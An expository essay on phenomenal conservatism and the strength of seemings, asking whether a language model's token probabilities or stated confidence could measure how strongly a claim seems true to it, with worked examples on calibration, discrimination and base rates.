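# Token probability and stated confidence as measures of how strongly something seems true to a language model

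## Seemings, model probabilities and calibration

A seeming is a state of mind in which a claim strikes a person as true. Many epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief) think that a seeming gives a person some justification for believing the claim, and that a stronger seeming gives more. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce two numbers that look like measures of a seeming's strength. One is the probability that a model assigns to each word it might write next. The other is the figure it writes when a user asks how sure it is. Researchers treat both as measures of a model's confidence. Whether they also measure how strongly something seems true to the model depends on what a seeming is and on where the numbers come from.

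### Seemings and justification

Philosophers usually introduce seemings by example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have short fins at their ends, which splay outward on one line and fold back over the other. The line with the outward fins looks longer, and this appearance is a perceptual seeming.

Logic gives an example of an intellectual seeming. If it is not both cold and raining, then either it is not cold or it is not raining. This is an instance of one of de Morgan's laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) quotes the philosopher George Bealer, who said that when someone first meets such a law, it often seems neither true nor false, but comes to seem true after a little thought. *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of Michael Huemer's book *Ethical Intuitionism*, gives the moral example that punishing someone for a crime they did not commit is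 unjust. This will seem true to most people before they have looked at any argument about it.

It is hard to say what these states have in common. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* contrasts them with other inclinations to believe instead of defining them. A person might be inclined to believe something because they want it to be true, because their friends believe it, or because believing it will annoy their parents. Being inclined to believe it because it just seems true is recognizably different, and this condition is the same whether the claim is about a cat on the couch or adding numbers.

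Huemer is the philosopher most closely associated with the view that seemings justify beliefs, which he calls phenomenal conservatism. *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (Huemer 2007) states the view for any person S and any claim p: "If it seems to S that p, then, in the absence of defeaters ..." Huemer added the words "at least some degree of" to his original 2001 version, with thanks to the philosopher Michael Tooley, so that nobody would take him to grant full justification to a person with only "a weak and wavering appearance."

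The strength of a seeming therefore matters to the theory from the start. Philosophers disagree about what strength consists in, but it's fairly clear that it helps settle conflicts between seemings. The two Müller-Lyer lines look unequal, for example, but when a ruler shows that they are equal, people trust the ruler. According to *Moral Knowledge*, they do so because it seems more clearly true to them that the measurement is accurate than that their glance was.

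The phrase "in the absence of defeaters" makes the justification prima facie, which means it holds unless there is a defeater. A defeater is information that removes or reduces a person's justification. Suppose someone seems to see a glass of water on a table. On Huemer's view, that is enough to justify believing that a glass is there. If their hand then passes through it and a dozen other people in the room report seeing no glass, they lose that justification.

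Epistemologists distinguish two kinds of defeater, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard example of each. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. For example, a stick half under water looks bent, but it feels straight to the touch. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the seeming is a poor guide, whether or not the claim is true. Someone who learns that red lamps are shining on a red-looking object has no evidence that the object is some other color, but they can no longer rely on how it looks. Zeller notes in *Seemings* that some philosophers would say a person who knows about the water illusion still has a slight justification for believing that the stick is bent, outweighed by a better one for believing that it is straight, while others would say the person has no justification for believing that it is bent.

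Huemer's main argument for the principle is that rejecting it is self-defeating. Apart from cases like self-deception and leaps of faith, people base their beliefs on how things seem to them. A belief is justified only if what it is based on is a source of justification. So if seemings are not a source of justification, no belief is justified, including the belief that they are not. This shows only that nobody could justifiably deny the principle. To conclude that the principle is true, Huemer also assumes that at least one belief is justified to some extent.

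Huemer's chief opponent in the 2007 paper, Laurence BonJour, accepts that intuition and introspection can justify beliefs but denies that sensory experience can do so in the same direct way. BonJour mainly objects that there is no obvious reason to think beliefs based on appearances are likely to be true. Huemer replies that this begs the question, since on his theory a seeming justifies a belief without further argument. He adds that BonJour himself rejects the demand for such a reason when others apply it to intuition.

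Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable method produced it, so how things seem matters only as far as seemings are reliable. Huemer objects with the case of a brain in a vat, whose experiences are just like ours but whose methods for forming beliefs about the world are hopelessly unreliable. Reliabilism implies that such a brain is always irrational, which he thinks is wrong. He repeats the objection in *Evidence Is Seemings*, which is drawn from a 2024 book chapter. Not everyone shares his intuition, but the dispute separates two things that a measure of confidence might get right: how things seem to the subject and how often the subject is correct.

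### Beliefs and credences

A seeming differs from a belief, because something can seem true to a person who believes it is false. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines believes they are equal, but one still looks longer. The same happens with abstract claims. It seems right that for any condition there is a set containing exactly the things that meet it. Logicians know that this principle leads to contradictions, but according to Huemer it still seems right.

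Ernest Sosa holds a version of the view that a seeming is an inclination to believe, which a person can resist. Tucker (2013) notes in *Seemings and Justification* that this view is appealing because we apparently already understand what an inclination is. Huemer raises three objections. First, a person may be so used to an illusion that they feel no inclination to believe it, though it looks the same to them as before. Second, people are sometimes inclined to believe things that do not seem true because they hope they are true. Third, seemings are supposed to explain why people are inclined to believe what they do, which they could hardly do if they were those same inclinations.

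Most supporters of phenomenal conservatism conclude that a seeming is an experience, or a special attitude toward a claim, with its own distinctive feel. Tucker points out that he and a stranger might have the same visual image of his wife's face, yet it would seem utterly obvious only to him that she is his wife. He admits that defenders fall back on examples and metaphors when critics ask them to describe the feel. Timothy Williamson reports that when he considers a standard philosophical example, he finds only a conscious inclination to believe. The disagreement matters for machines because a system that feels nothing could still have an inclination, but not an experience.

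Credence is a different thing again. It is a degree of belief in a claim, all things considered, on a scale from 0 to 1. Jackson (2020), in *The relationship between belief and credence*, puts her own credence that 1 + 1 = 2 at about 0.9999 and her credence that tomorrow will be sunny at about 0.9. Credences and seemings both come in degrees, so it is easy to run them together, but they can come apart in either direction. For someone who has just measured the Müller-Lyer lines, the top line may look longer as forcefully as ever while their credence that it is longer sits near 0. Now take someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of 100. Their credence that it will lose should be 0.99. That figure comes from counting tickets, and nothing about this particular ticket need strike them as a loser. (It may well seem to them that the ticket will *probably* lose, but that is another claim.)

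A person's credence depends on everything they have to go on, including memory, testimony and any known defeaters. A seeming is only one of these inputs. So a number that is a good candidate for a model's credence may not measure how strongly something seems true to the model.

### How a language model produces its numbers

Keeling and Street (2024) describe how a language model processes text in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. The model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Each token in its vocabulary has an ID number, and the model converts each ID in the input into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places the token near others with similar uses. A stack of processing blocks then repeatedly revises these lists so that each one reflects how its token relates to the tokens around it.

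The model uses the last block's output to compute a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the logits into token probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, with higher logits giving higher probabilities. Each probability is the model's estimate of how likely that token is to come next, given the text so far.

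The estimates come from training. A model has many adjustable parameters, in some cases hundreds of billions. As it predicts tokens in huge quantities of internet text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to give more probability to the token that actually followed.

The model writes by picking each token at random, weighted by probability. Asked who directed *Fight Club*, it might pick "David." It then adds that token to the text, computes new probabilities, and might pick "Fincher" next.

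Given the same question, a model might put most of its probability on "The," on the way to writing "The director was David Fincher," and very little on "David." The low probability for "David" would then reflect how the sentence is likely to start, rather than doubt about who made the film. Keeling and Street state the general problem, which is that a credence concerns a proposition, while a token probability concerns a token. Researchers have several ways of relating the two, but none is straightforward.

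The other number, stated confidence, is easier to get. A user can ask the model how confident it is that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it may write "99%." The technical literature also calls this verbalized confidence. The model produces it like any other text, drawing the token "99" and then the token "%," each with its own probability. If "99" had a probability of 0.4 and most of the rest was on "95" and "90," then the model had a 0.4 chance of stating 99% confidence, and a second run could easily produce a different figure.

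Keeling and Street argue that when researchers call such numbers a model's confidence, they generally mean it literally, as a claim about the model's credences. In 2024 they concluded that it is at least plausible that language models have credences, but that the evidence was inconclusive and the usual ways of measuring credences might fail to track them even if they exist.

### Calibration and discrimination

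BonJour wanted a reason to think that what seems true is likely to be true. For a language model, researchers can look for such a reason by asking it many questions with known answers, recording a confidence for each answer it gives, and comparing those confidences with whether the answers were correct.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims it assigns 80% confidence are true, and likewise at other confidence levels. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong.

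Researchers usually summarize miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups with similar confidence, find the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighting each group by its size. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. Suppose a model gives ten answers 90% confidence and gets seven right, then gives ten others 60% confidence and gets six right. The differences are 0.20 and 0, and each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

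A user who learned of this record would have an undercutting defeater for the model's 90% answers, as in the red-lamp case. They would have good reason not to trust the 90% figure, but no evidence that any particular answer was false.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. In the invented case, thirteen right answers and seven wrong ones make 91 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 28 pairs, the wrong answer does in 18, and 45 are ties, so the AUROC is about 0.55, barely above chance.

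A model can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Thirteen of the twenty answers were right, so a model that gave 65% every time would be perfectly calibrated on them, with an ECE of 0. But its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC would be 0.5 because every right answer would tie with every wrong one. A model that gave 30% to each right answer and 20% to each wrong one would have an AUROC of 1, but its ECE would be above 0.5 because its confidence in the right answers would be far too low.

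People do not feel the strength of a seeming as a percentage, so we can ask whether it is calibrated only after someone has matched it to a scale. We can still ask about discrimination, which is whether claims that seem more strongly true are more often true. Keeling and Street quote a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues, who work on teaching models to express uncertainty, that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person. A model's token probabilities or stated confidence could therefore score well on calibration or discrimination without measuring how strongly a claim seems true to the model, if anything seems true to it at all. Good scores would leave open which of these numbers, if any, could be to a model what the strength of a seeming is to a person.

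## What makes one seeming stronger than another

Some claims seem obviously true and others only faintly so. Philosophers have offered three main accounts of this difference. One is that a stronger seeming has more of a certain feel. Another is that it creates a stronger inclination to believe. The newest is that an experience itself includes a degree of confidence in what it presents. Psychologists have studied what people's feelings of confidence depend on, which is only partly the same subject.

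### Felt force

Huemer calls the distinctive feel of a seeming its "forcefulness." Tucker prefers "assertiveness," and describes a seeming as "recommending" a claim or "assuring" a person that it is true. William Tolhurst wrote of "the feel of truth." McAllister, in *Seemings as Sui Generis*, treats these as names for one quality. He uses "forcefulness" because many philosophers also call beliefs assertive, and beliefs need not feel like anything.

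He explains the quality by comparing seemings with imaginings. He can imagine being in Middle Earth during *The Lord of the Rings*, but the scene does not feel true to him. Similarly, someone can read in a children's story that a man named Alexander lived long ago without being at all inclined to believe it. If they then ask themselves whether a man of that name really did live long ago, it may well seem true. The same claim has force only in the second case. Force is therefore different from vividness, since a reader might picture Middle Earth in far more detail than any historical Alexander.

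The force of a seeming also differs from conviction. If a helium balloon is floating in a parked car and the driver steps on the gas, the balloon moves forward because the denser air piles up at the back and pushes it. McAllister points out that someone can understand the physics and accept this conclusion while it still seems to them that the balloon will move backward.

These cases distinguish states that have force from states that lack it, but they don't show much about how force varies. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio report in *Not So Phenomenal!* that phenomenal conservatives usually think the feel comes in degrees, so seemings can be stronger or weaker. But the account supplies no unit for these degrees. People can say that one claim seems more obvious than another, much as they can say that one pain is worse than another, but probably no claim seems exactly twice as true as another.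 If strength is a feel, we can probably rank seemings by strength but not measure how much stronger one is than another.

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio doubt that there are seemings over and above ordinary experiences. They suggest that "it seems that p" may just mean, roughly, that there is something in favor of p from a certain person's perspective, without implying that the person believes it. "I have the impression that p" works in a similar way. If they are right, a strong seeming might be no more than a claim that looks well supported, and there would be no extra feeling to measure. They only sketch this view.

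### A pull toward belief

Sosa thinks an intellectual seeming is a pull of the kind people feel from conflicting considerations when they are making up their minds. Taylor (2015), in *What seemings seem to be*, also argues that we can plausibly identify seemings with conscious inclinations to form a belief. On this view, a stronger seeming is just a stronger inclination. One could gauge its strength from behavior, by how much contrary evidence it takes to stop someone from believing the claim.

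One of Huemer's objections was that people who are used to an illusion, such as the Müller-Lyer lines, may feel no inclination to believe it. McAllister thinks the best reply comes from Joshua Earlenbaugh and Bernard Molyneux, who distinguish competing inclinations from net ones. A dieter looking at a cake may be inclined to eat it and equally inclined to stick to the diet. The dieter has no net inclination but still has both inclinations. Similarly, someone who has measured the lines might still be inclined to believe that one is longer, but have no net inclination to believe it because they know the lines are equal.

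McAllister answers that we would notice the inclination. The dieter feels torn, while people looking at lines they have already measured do not. This is some evidence against the inclination account, but perhaps less than he thinks. Measuring the lines settles their length more completely than a diet usually settles whether to eat cake, and an inclination overruled so decisively might leave little sense of a struggle.

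If seemings are inclinations, a seeming's strength has to be the strength of one competing inclination rather than the person's net inclination. The net inclination depends on everything else the person knows, so it would vanish as soon as they measured the lines, and it would be hard to tell apart from their credence.

Huemer also objected that seemings explain why people are inclined to believe things, and so cannot be those inclinations. Suppose someone says they are inclined to believe that a white cat is on the couch because it seems that way. Taylor replies that they mean they are having the sensations they usually have when a white cat is on a couch, and that those sensations cause the inclination. McAllister objects that this can't work for every case. It seems true that everything is identical to itself, but no particular sensations go with that claim.

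Hope causes more trouble for the inclination account, since it can incline people to believe things that don't seem true to them. A defender might exclude such cases by counting only inclinations that aim at the truth, but it is hard to say which those are. Andrew Cullison considers counting only inclinations that come from faculties whose purpose is to produce true beliefs. A brain in a vat might have no such faculties, yet things would still seem true to it. McAllister adds the case of a benevolent demon who makes someone inclined to believe whatever they want to be true, and then makes all of it come true. The faculty that produces these inclinations is reliable, as the demon intended, but the person's wishes still aren't seemings.

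McAllister concludes that an inclination aims at the truth only when the claim's *apparent* truth causes it. In that case, he says, the state in which the claim appears true is a better candidate for the seeming than the inclination that this state causes. Even someone who rejects that conclusion should accept that the total inclination to believe a claim can overstate how true it seems.

### Confidence in the experience itself

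*Perceptual Confidence* (Morrison 2016) describes an observer watching a figure approach from far away. At first it looks as though the figure could be the observer's friend Isaac. At fifty meters it looks as though it's probably Isaac, and at a few meters it is plainly him. The observer's credence that it is Isaac rises as the figure gets closer. Morrison thinks the confidence that the visual experience itself assigns to that possibility rises too, a view he calls perceptual confidence. On the more common view, which he calls post-perceptual confidence, an experience just presents things as being a certain way, and degrees of confidence come in later, with belief.

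His main argument considers what would happen if you trusted your experience completely. At some point you would be only slightly more confident than not that the man is Isaac, perhaps 55%, rather than jumping from zero confidence to certainty. This makes sense if the experience slightly favors Isaac. But if it simply presents the man as Isaac, trusting it completely should make you certain, and if it presents him as someone else, your confidence should be zero.

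Morrison considers several other explanations. If the experience presented the man as "either Isaac or Aaron," it would give you no reason to lean toward Isaac. The lean also does not seem to depend on your beliefs, such as a background belief that figures who look like this turn out to be Isaac 55% of the time. If you learn that Isaac is out of town, the man still looks as though he could be Isaac, and looks more like him as he gets closer.

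He makes a similar argument about an oval seen out of the corner of the eye. Someone who trusted this experience would be most confident in one elongation and less confident in elongations further from it. If the experience presented only a range of elongations, they would be equally confident in every elongation within that range.

Morrison suggests that intuitions, like perceptual experiences, may come with degrees of confidence. If so, this account comes closest to giving the strength of a seeming a number. But he does not think the numbers have to obey the laws of probability. Your perceptual confidence that it's Isaac and your perceptual confidence that it isn't might not add up to 100%, and that wouldn't make you irrational, since you don't control your experiences.

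The vision scientist Denison (2017), in *Precision, Not Confidence, Describes the Uncertainty of Perceptual Experience*, argues that confidence attaches to decisions, not experiences. Suppose you see a tablecloth by candlelight and someone asks how confident you are about its color. You might say "very," because it is clearly red and not blue, or "not very," because it could be scarlet or crimson. Your experience is the same either way, but your confidence depends on which question you think you are answering. Denison thinks that confidence requires four steps: the mind represents what it perceives, settles on a question, identifies the possible answers, and assigns a probability to each. Experience does not require the last three. If it did come with confidence, she argues, every glance might have to include hundreds of confidence ratings for questions nobody had asked.

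She proposes that experience has precision, meaning how finely it distinguishes one color, shape or position from another. Someone looking at an eye chart without their glasses has an experience with low precision. They may be able to tell letters with curves from letters made only of straight lines, but not an E from an F. The same blurry experience therefore supports high confidence about whether a letter has curves and low confidence about whether it is an E or an F.

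Denison adds that experience doesn't feel like a set of probabilities. The Necker cube is a line drawing that people can see as a cube viewed from either of two angles. We see one cube at a time, and it looks quite definite, whereas if perception gave us probabilities, we should see both at about 50% confidence. She also compares a sharp black dot seen without glasses to a black smudge seen with them. She thinks the two experiences are identical, though it would be strange to say that the smudge is *probably* in the middle of the area it covers.

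Morrison (2017), in *Perceptual Confidence and Categorization*, replies that most of this dispute is about words. Denison uses "confidence" for the probability that a decision is correct, while Morrison uses it for any subjective probability that a person's mind assigns to a possibility. If what Denison calls precision is a conscious spread of probability over possible colors or shapes, it is an example of perceptual confidence in his sense. He compares experience to a weatherman who gives the probability of rain. On the traditional view, experience is like a weatherman who says only that it will or won't rain. Listeners can discount either forecast if they think the weatherman is unreliable.

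Morrison finds two real disagreements. The first is whether perception sorts things into categories before anyone asks a question. He thinks it does, because people recognize a face or hear "ba" instead of "pa" too quickly to have deliberated. He notes that Denison herself describes an automatic selection between the two cubes, but admits that nobody can fully explain why perception gives an all-or-nothing answer there and a graded one elsewhere. The second disagreement is about the dot and the smudge. Morrison says that blur from bad focus usually seems to belong to your view of the page and makes you want to refocus, while a smudge seems to belong to the page.

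Denison's worry about unasked questions is weaker when someone is already considering a claim. Someone wondering whether lying is wrong has already picked a question, so their mind need not have rated every other question in advance. But she is right that how clearly someone sees differs from how strongly any particular claim seems true to them.

Raleigh and Vindrola, in *Perceptual experience and degrees of belief*, doubt that we need perceptual confidence to explain these cases. Experiences often leave details open. You might see that a person is about six feet tall without seeing their exact height. As Isaac approaches, you see his shape and hair color more exactly, which could explain why the experience changes. They also point out that imagination can be unclear in much the same way. Someone can imagine a red oval with no particular elongation or shade, but imagining it doesn't make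 them at all confident that such an oval exists.

Morrison (2023), in *Third-personal evidence for perceptual confidence*, judges the scientific evidence that degrees of confidence belong to conscious experience "supportive but not decisive." It is hard to design an experiment that reveals whether they belong to the experience or only to the processing around it. In one kind of experiment that Morrison discussed in 2016, people judge which of two cylinders is taller by looking at them on a screen and feeling them at the same time. When the experimenters make the image conflict with what the hands feel, people usually rely on the image if it is sharp and on their hands if the image is poor. Their brains must be weighing the two sources, but this could happen before, during or after the experience.

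### Strong, weak and probable

A weak seeming that something is true is easy to confuse with a seeming that it is probable. McAllister describes someone who passes a roulette table and, for no known reason, has the impression that the ball will land on red, although their evidence makes this only about 50% likely. That impression might be strong or faint. A more sober person might have no impression about where the ball will land, while it seems perfectly obvious to them that red has about an even chance.

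A weak hunch that a roulette ball will land on red and a clear sense that red has about an even chance could leave two people with the same credence, but the two states differ in content as well as strength. If the ball lands on black, the hunch was false, however faint it was, while the impression of the odds was still true.

Morrison similarly warns against confusing confidence with chance in perception. Suppose you roll a basketball and can't tell exactly how far away it stopped. You might have 50% confidence that it is eight meters away, or that confidence might belong to your experience itself. Either way, it would be a mistake to say that your experience presents a 50% chance that the ball is there, because the ball has already stopped and the chance is either 100% or zero.

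Uncertainty may belong to the content of an experience rather than to its strength. Sarah Moss, whom Raleigh and Vindrola quote, suggests that someone looking at a cloth in poor light may have an experience whose content is that the cloth is probably green. Morrison might instead call this a middling confidence that the cloth is green. Ordinary language doesn't separate the two, since "that looks as though it's probably Isaac" could describe either. A figure such as 60% is ambiguous in the same way. It might express a faint seeming that a claim is true, or a very clear sense that the odds are three to two in its favor.

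### What feelings of confidence track

Psychologists usually study confidence by having people answer questions and rate how sure they are. In 2011, Koriat tested an explanation of these ratings, the self-consistency model, in *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments*. The model is based on the idea that people can't directly tell whether their answers are right, so their confidence has to depend on something else.

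In Koriat's model, someone choosing between two answers goes through several considerations, or ways of looking at the question, without necessarily being aware of them. Each favors one answer. The person chooses the answer that most of them favor, and their confidence depends on how well the considerations agree. Koriat measures agreement as 1 − √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share that favors a given answer. The measure is 0.5 for an even split and 1 when all of them agree. With seven considerations, a six-to-one split gives 0.65 and a four-to-three split about 0.51.

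In the model, different people also draw on much the same pool of considerations. Suppose that three quarters of the pool favors answer A and the rest favors B. A random sample of seven will then have a majority for A about 93% of the time. At least six of the seven will favor A in about 44% of samples, and B in only about 0.1%. People who choose B will therefore usually do so by a narrow margin. They should be less confident than people who choose A, even though they don't know what anyone else chose.

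In the first experiment, 39 psychology students chose the longer line in each of 40 pairs of line drawings and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They went through the set five times, in a new random order each time. Koriat had chosen the pairs after an exploratory study, so that the set would include enough pairs that most people were likely to get wrong.

In later rounds, students repeated their first choice about 76% of the time, and the more confident they had been, the more likely they were to repeat it. When Koriat grouped the first-round ratings into six bands, the rank correlation between confidence and repetition was 0.94. When students changed their minds about a pair from round to round, their confidence averaged 62.7 for the answer they chose more often and 59.0 for the other. They also gave the more frequent answer faster, in an average of 5.4 seconds compared with 7.3.

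Students may simply have remembered their earlier choices and become surer of them. So Koriat looked at confidence in the first round, when students had no earlier choices to remember. It averaged 69.2 for choices they went on to repeat at least twice, and 60.3 for the rest.

Confidence also followed an answer's popularity rather than its truth. Correct answers came with more confidence than wrong ones when most students chose the correct line, and with less when most chose the wrong line. Confidence was a good guide to accuracy only because most people are right on most questions.

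These results fit the model well, but Koriat could not observe the considerations themselves. He inferred them from repeated choices and response times. The gap between usual and unusual answers was also less than four points on a 100-point scale, and a correlation across six groups tells us little about how well any single rating predicts what a person will do next. (Researchers now measure agreement among a language model's repeated answers in a similar spirit.)

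People probably don't keep an exact tally of considerations. Koriat thinks they go by rougher cues, such as how long an answer took, how much effort it needed and how conflicted they felt. Speed works as a cue because an answer comes quickly when the considerations agree. Psychologists call the ease of reaching an answer "fluency", and they call the sense that an answer that has just come to mind is correct a "feeling of rightness". Koriat holds that cues like ease and speed can make people feel certain without reasoning from those cues.

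How easily reasons come to mind can even affect confidence more than the evidence they provide. Koriat describes an earlier study in which he and his colleagues asked some people for one reason for their answer and others for four. Those who gave four were less confident, presumably because four reasons are harder to think of than one. Denison cites another study in which people altered activity in frontal and parietal areas through neurofeedback, a technique that gives them signals about their own brain activity. Their confidence changed, but their accuracy did not. Confidence therefore depends on much besides how well someone perceives.

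### Strength without belief

Koriat's students rated their confidence that their answers were correct, so they could draw on anything they knew. Such a rating may be closer to a credence than to the strength of a seeming. The two might differ little for most of the pairs, but they would differ greatly for the Müller-Lyer lines.

A student who has measured those lines should rate their confidence that one is longer near 0, no matter how much longer it still looks. To detect the seeming, a researcher would have to ask how the lines look, not how sure the student is about their lengths.

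Logan Gage has suggested that in such a case it still seems true only that one line *appears* longer, not that it *is* longer. McAllister grants that this may be so for some people, but says that to others it still seems that one line is longer. Examples from outside vision support McAllister. Sinan Dogramaci, according to Morrison, finds it intuitive that there are more non-prime numbers than primes, although he knows otherwise. (The members of the two infinite sets can be paired off one to one.) Morrison says he has a stronger intuition that incest between consenting adults is wrong than that lying is wrong, even though he doesn't believe that such incest is wrong.

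All three accounts of strength can allow for this, since the feel of truth may persist, a competing inclination may remain after being outweighed, or an experience may still assign high confidence. How strong a seeming is remains a separate question from how much justification it provides. Raleigh and Vindrola point out that a person's credence should not simply copy the confidence of their experience, because someone who knows about the illusion should not become confident that the lines are unequal.

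### Conditions on strength

The accounts disagree about what strength is, but they agree on enough to rule out some candidates. Anything that counts as the strength of a seeming should meet five conditions.

1. It attaches to a claim rather than to words. A seeming is accurate if things are the way they seem. Two people can share a seeming and put it in different languages, and someone looking at the Müller-Lyer lines need not put it into words at all.

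2. It comes in degrees. These don't have to be precise or obey the laws of probability, but it must be possible for one claim to seem more strongly true than another.

3. It can stay high when credence falls. A quantity that always dropped as soon as someone learned about an illusion would be tracking what they believed.

4. It exists before any report of it. The approaching figure looks like Isaac whether or not the observer says so. Denison could accept this even though she thinks confidence has to wait for a question, because a person can settle a question in their own mind and never tell anyone the answer.

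5. It pushes toward belief. This distinguishes a seeming from a vivid daydream. The push does not have to succeed, and on the inclination account it is all that a seeming is.

A sixth condition, that strength must be felt, is disputed. If strength is a feel, as Huemer and McAllister think, nothing unfelt can have it. Morrison likewise defines perceptual experiences as conscious, and even Sosa and Taylor have conscious inclinations in mind. But Tucker states the inclination account more broadly, as the view that a seeming is an "inclination, disposition, or attraction to believe," and people can have dispositions they never notice. An unfelt disposition to believe could meet the other five conditions. Philosophers who think seemings are essentially experiences would say that such a disposition only functions like a seeming, while someone who accepts the broader account could say that it is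 one.

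## How much justification a seeming of a given strength provides

Huemer's 2001 principle applied to seemings of any strength, so even a faint one was enough to justify a belief if there were no defeaters. For this reason, he weakened the principle in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* to say that a seeming provides "some degree" of justification.

The weaker principle leaves open when a seeming provides enough justification for belief. Moretti (2017), in *Inferential seemings and the problem of reflective awareness*, suggests that Huemer still assumes a clear and firm seeming is enough if there are no defeaters. Moretti thinks most of the debate is about this stronger version, and he finds it convincing because of an argument from Matthew McGrath. If something seems true to you, and you have no good evidence that it is false or that the seeming is unreliable, you could believe it, disbelieve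 it or suspend judgment. You have no reason to disbelieve it or to suspend judgment, so McGrath concludes that belief is the only reasonable attitude.

Smithies, in *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism*, makes Huemer's view more quantitative by holding that the justification a seeming provides is proportional to its strength. When seemings conflict, their relative strengths determine how much justification remains. Taken literally, "proportional" would mean that a seeming twice as strong gives twice as much justification. If we can only rank seemings by strength, we can say only that a stronger one gives more justification.

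Smithies accepts that every seeming gives some justification but denies that all justification comes from seemings. He also thinks a state's strength matters only if the state has the right kind of force. People with blindsight report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess well about what is there. Tucker has suggested that they have weak seemings. Smithies replies that they may have only hunches. Hunches, he says, don't present the world as seeing does, so they can't justify beliefs in the same way, and presumably a stronger hunch couldn't either.

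### Equal force and different base rates

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio attack an idea they call Content Irrelevance, which would make it easy to defend a principle like Moretti's. It says that a person who has two equally forceful seemings and no other evidence should be equally confident in the two claims, whatever the claims are about. It still allows content to matter through defeaters. For example, someone who knows that they are red-green color-blind has reason to distrust an object's looking red, but perhaps not its looking blue.

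The objection is that confidence in a claim should also depend on its base rate, which is how likely the claim was in the first place. Suppose that 10% of people are ill, and that an ill person has a 90% chance of seeming ill to you, while a healthy person has a 10% chance. Out of 1,000 people, 100 are ill and 90 of those seem ill, while 900 are healthy and 90 of those seem ill too. Only half of the people who seem ill are ill, so you should be 50% confident that someone who seems ill is ill, rather than 90%.

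Now suppose a painting strikes you as the most beautiful in the world. You are an extraordinarily good judge, so the most beautiful painting would have a 99.9% chance of striking you this way, and any other would have only a 0.1% chance. If there are 100,000 paintings and you are equally likely to be looking at any of them, about 100 of the others would also strike you this way, so the probability that this one is the most beautiful is just under 0.01.

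It helps to separate what the seeming contributes from what was there already. The Bayes factor is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. It multiplies the odds:

odds after the seeming = odds before it × Bayes factor

When someone seems ill, the Bayes factor is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. When the painting seems the most beautiful, the Bayes factor is 0.999 ÷ 0.001 = 999, which turns odds of 1 to 99,999 into about 1 to 100. The second seeming is therefore much stronger evidence than the first, but the painting is still much less likely to be the most beautiful than the person is to be ill.

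Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio do not specify how forceful either seeming is. If the two seemings are equally forceful, Content Irrelevance requires equal confidence in the two claims, which would be a mistake given the numbers.

The painting example is a little contrived, but the same problem comes up with two sticks that look the same length. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio suppose the sticks have a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching perfectly and a 1 in 100 chance of being close but not matching. They generously allow a 50% chance that your eyesight can detect any difference, however small. If it can't, sticks that are close but don't match have a 10% chance of looking the same, and sticks that match have a 90% chance. On these figures, the probability that two sticks match, given that they look the same, is less than 2%. Near misses are so much more common than perfect matches that most pairs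 that look the same are near misses.

Detailed seemings cause another difficulty. Suppose something looks red and round, and that this makes it 60% likely to be red and, independently, 60% likely to be round. The probability that it is both is only 36%. If the two properties are equally likely, each has to be above about 71% for the combination to be more likely than not. With ten such properties, each would have to be above about 93%. So even if a seeming only has to make its content more likely than not, a rich experience would need to support great confidence in every detail.

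These cases count against the 2001 principle, and also against Moretti's version of it, since a painting can strike someone very clearly and firmly as the most beautiful in the world. They also suggest that McGrath drew a conclusion too quickly. It seems reasonable to suspend judgment, or even to doubt that this painting is the most beautiful, when there are 100,000 to choose from.

The 2007 principle does much better, because the painting's probability rises almost a thousandfold, which is surely "some degree" of justification. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio have counterexamples to that principle too, but they are odder. For example, if it seems to someone that there are no seemings, then at least one seeming exists, so the claim is certainly false.

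A phenomenal conservative might reply that a low base rate is itself a defeater. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio answer that this would make the principle trivial, because it would amount to the claim that a seeming makes its content probable except when it doesn't. Another reply is that justification requires good enough reasons and need not follow the rules of probability. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio think the problem still arises. If two sticks look exactly the same length, a very good explanation is that they are close in length and human eyesight is limited, and a person with good reasons should take that explanation seriously.

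Phenomenal conservatives could also say that seemings generally, but not always, support their contents. But then it's hard to see what makes seemings special. As Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio point out, a claim is also generally more likely to be true if some intelligent being believes it.

### Experience as an input

All of these calculations treat the evidence as a fact about the person, namely that it seems to them that the painting is the most beautiful. They use ordinary conditionalization, in which someone who becomes certain of a piece of evidence gives each claim the probability it previously had conditional on that evidence. But an experience may make a claim about the world more likely without making anything certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a rule for this, now called Jeffrey conditionalization. The experience changes the probability of some claim X, and the probability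 of any other claim Y follows:

new P(Y) = new P(X) × old P(Y given X) + new P(not X) × old P(Y given not X)

Suppose there is a 30% chance that an object is red and a 10% chance that it is a red apple. If it is red, there is a one-in-three chance that it is an apple. Looking at the object raises the probability that it is red to 90% but doesn't change that one-in-three chance, so the probability that it is a red apple rises to 30%.

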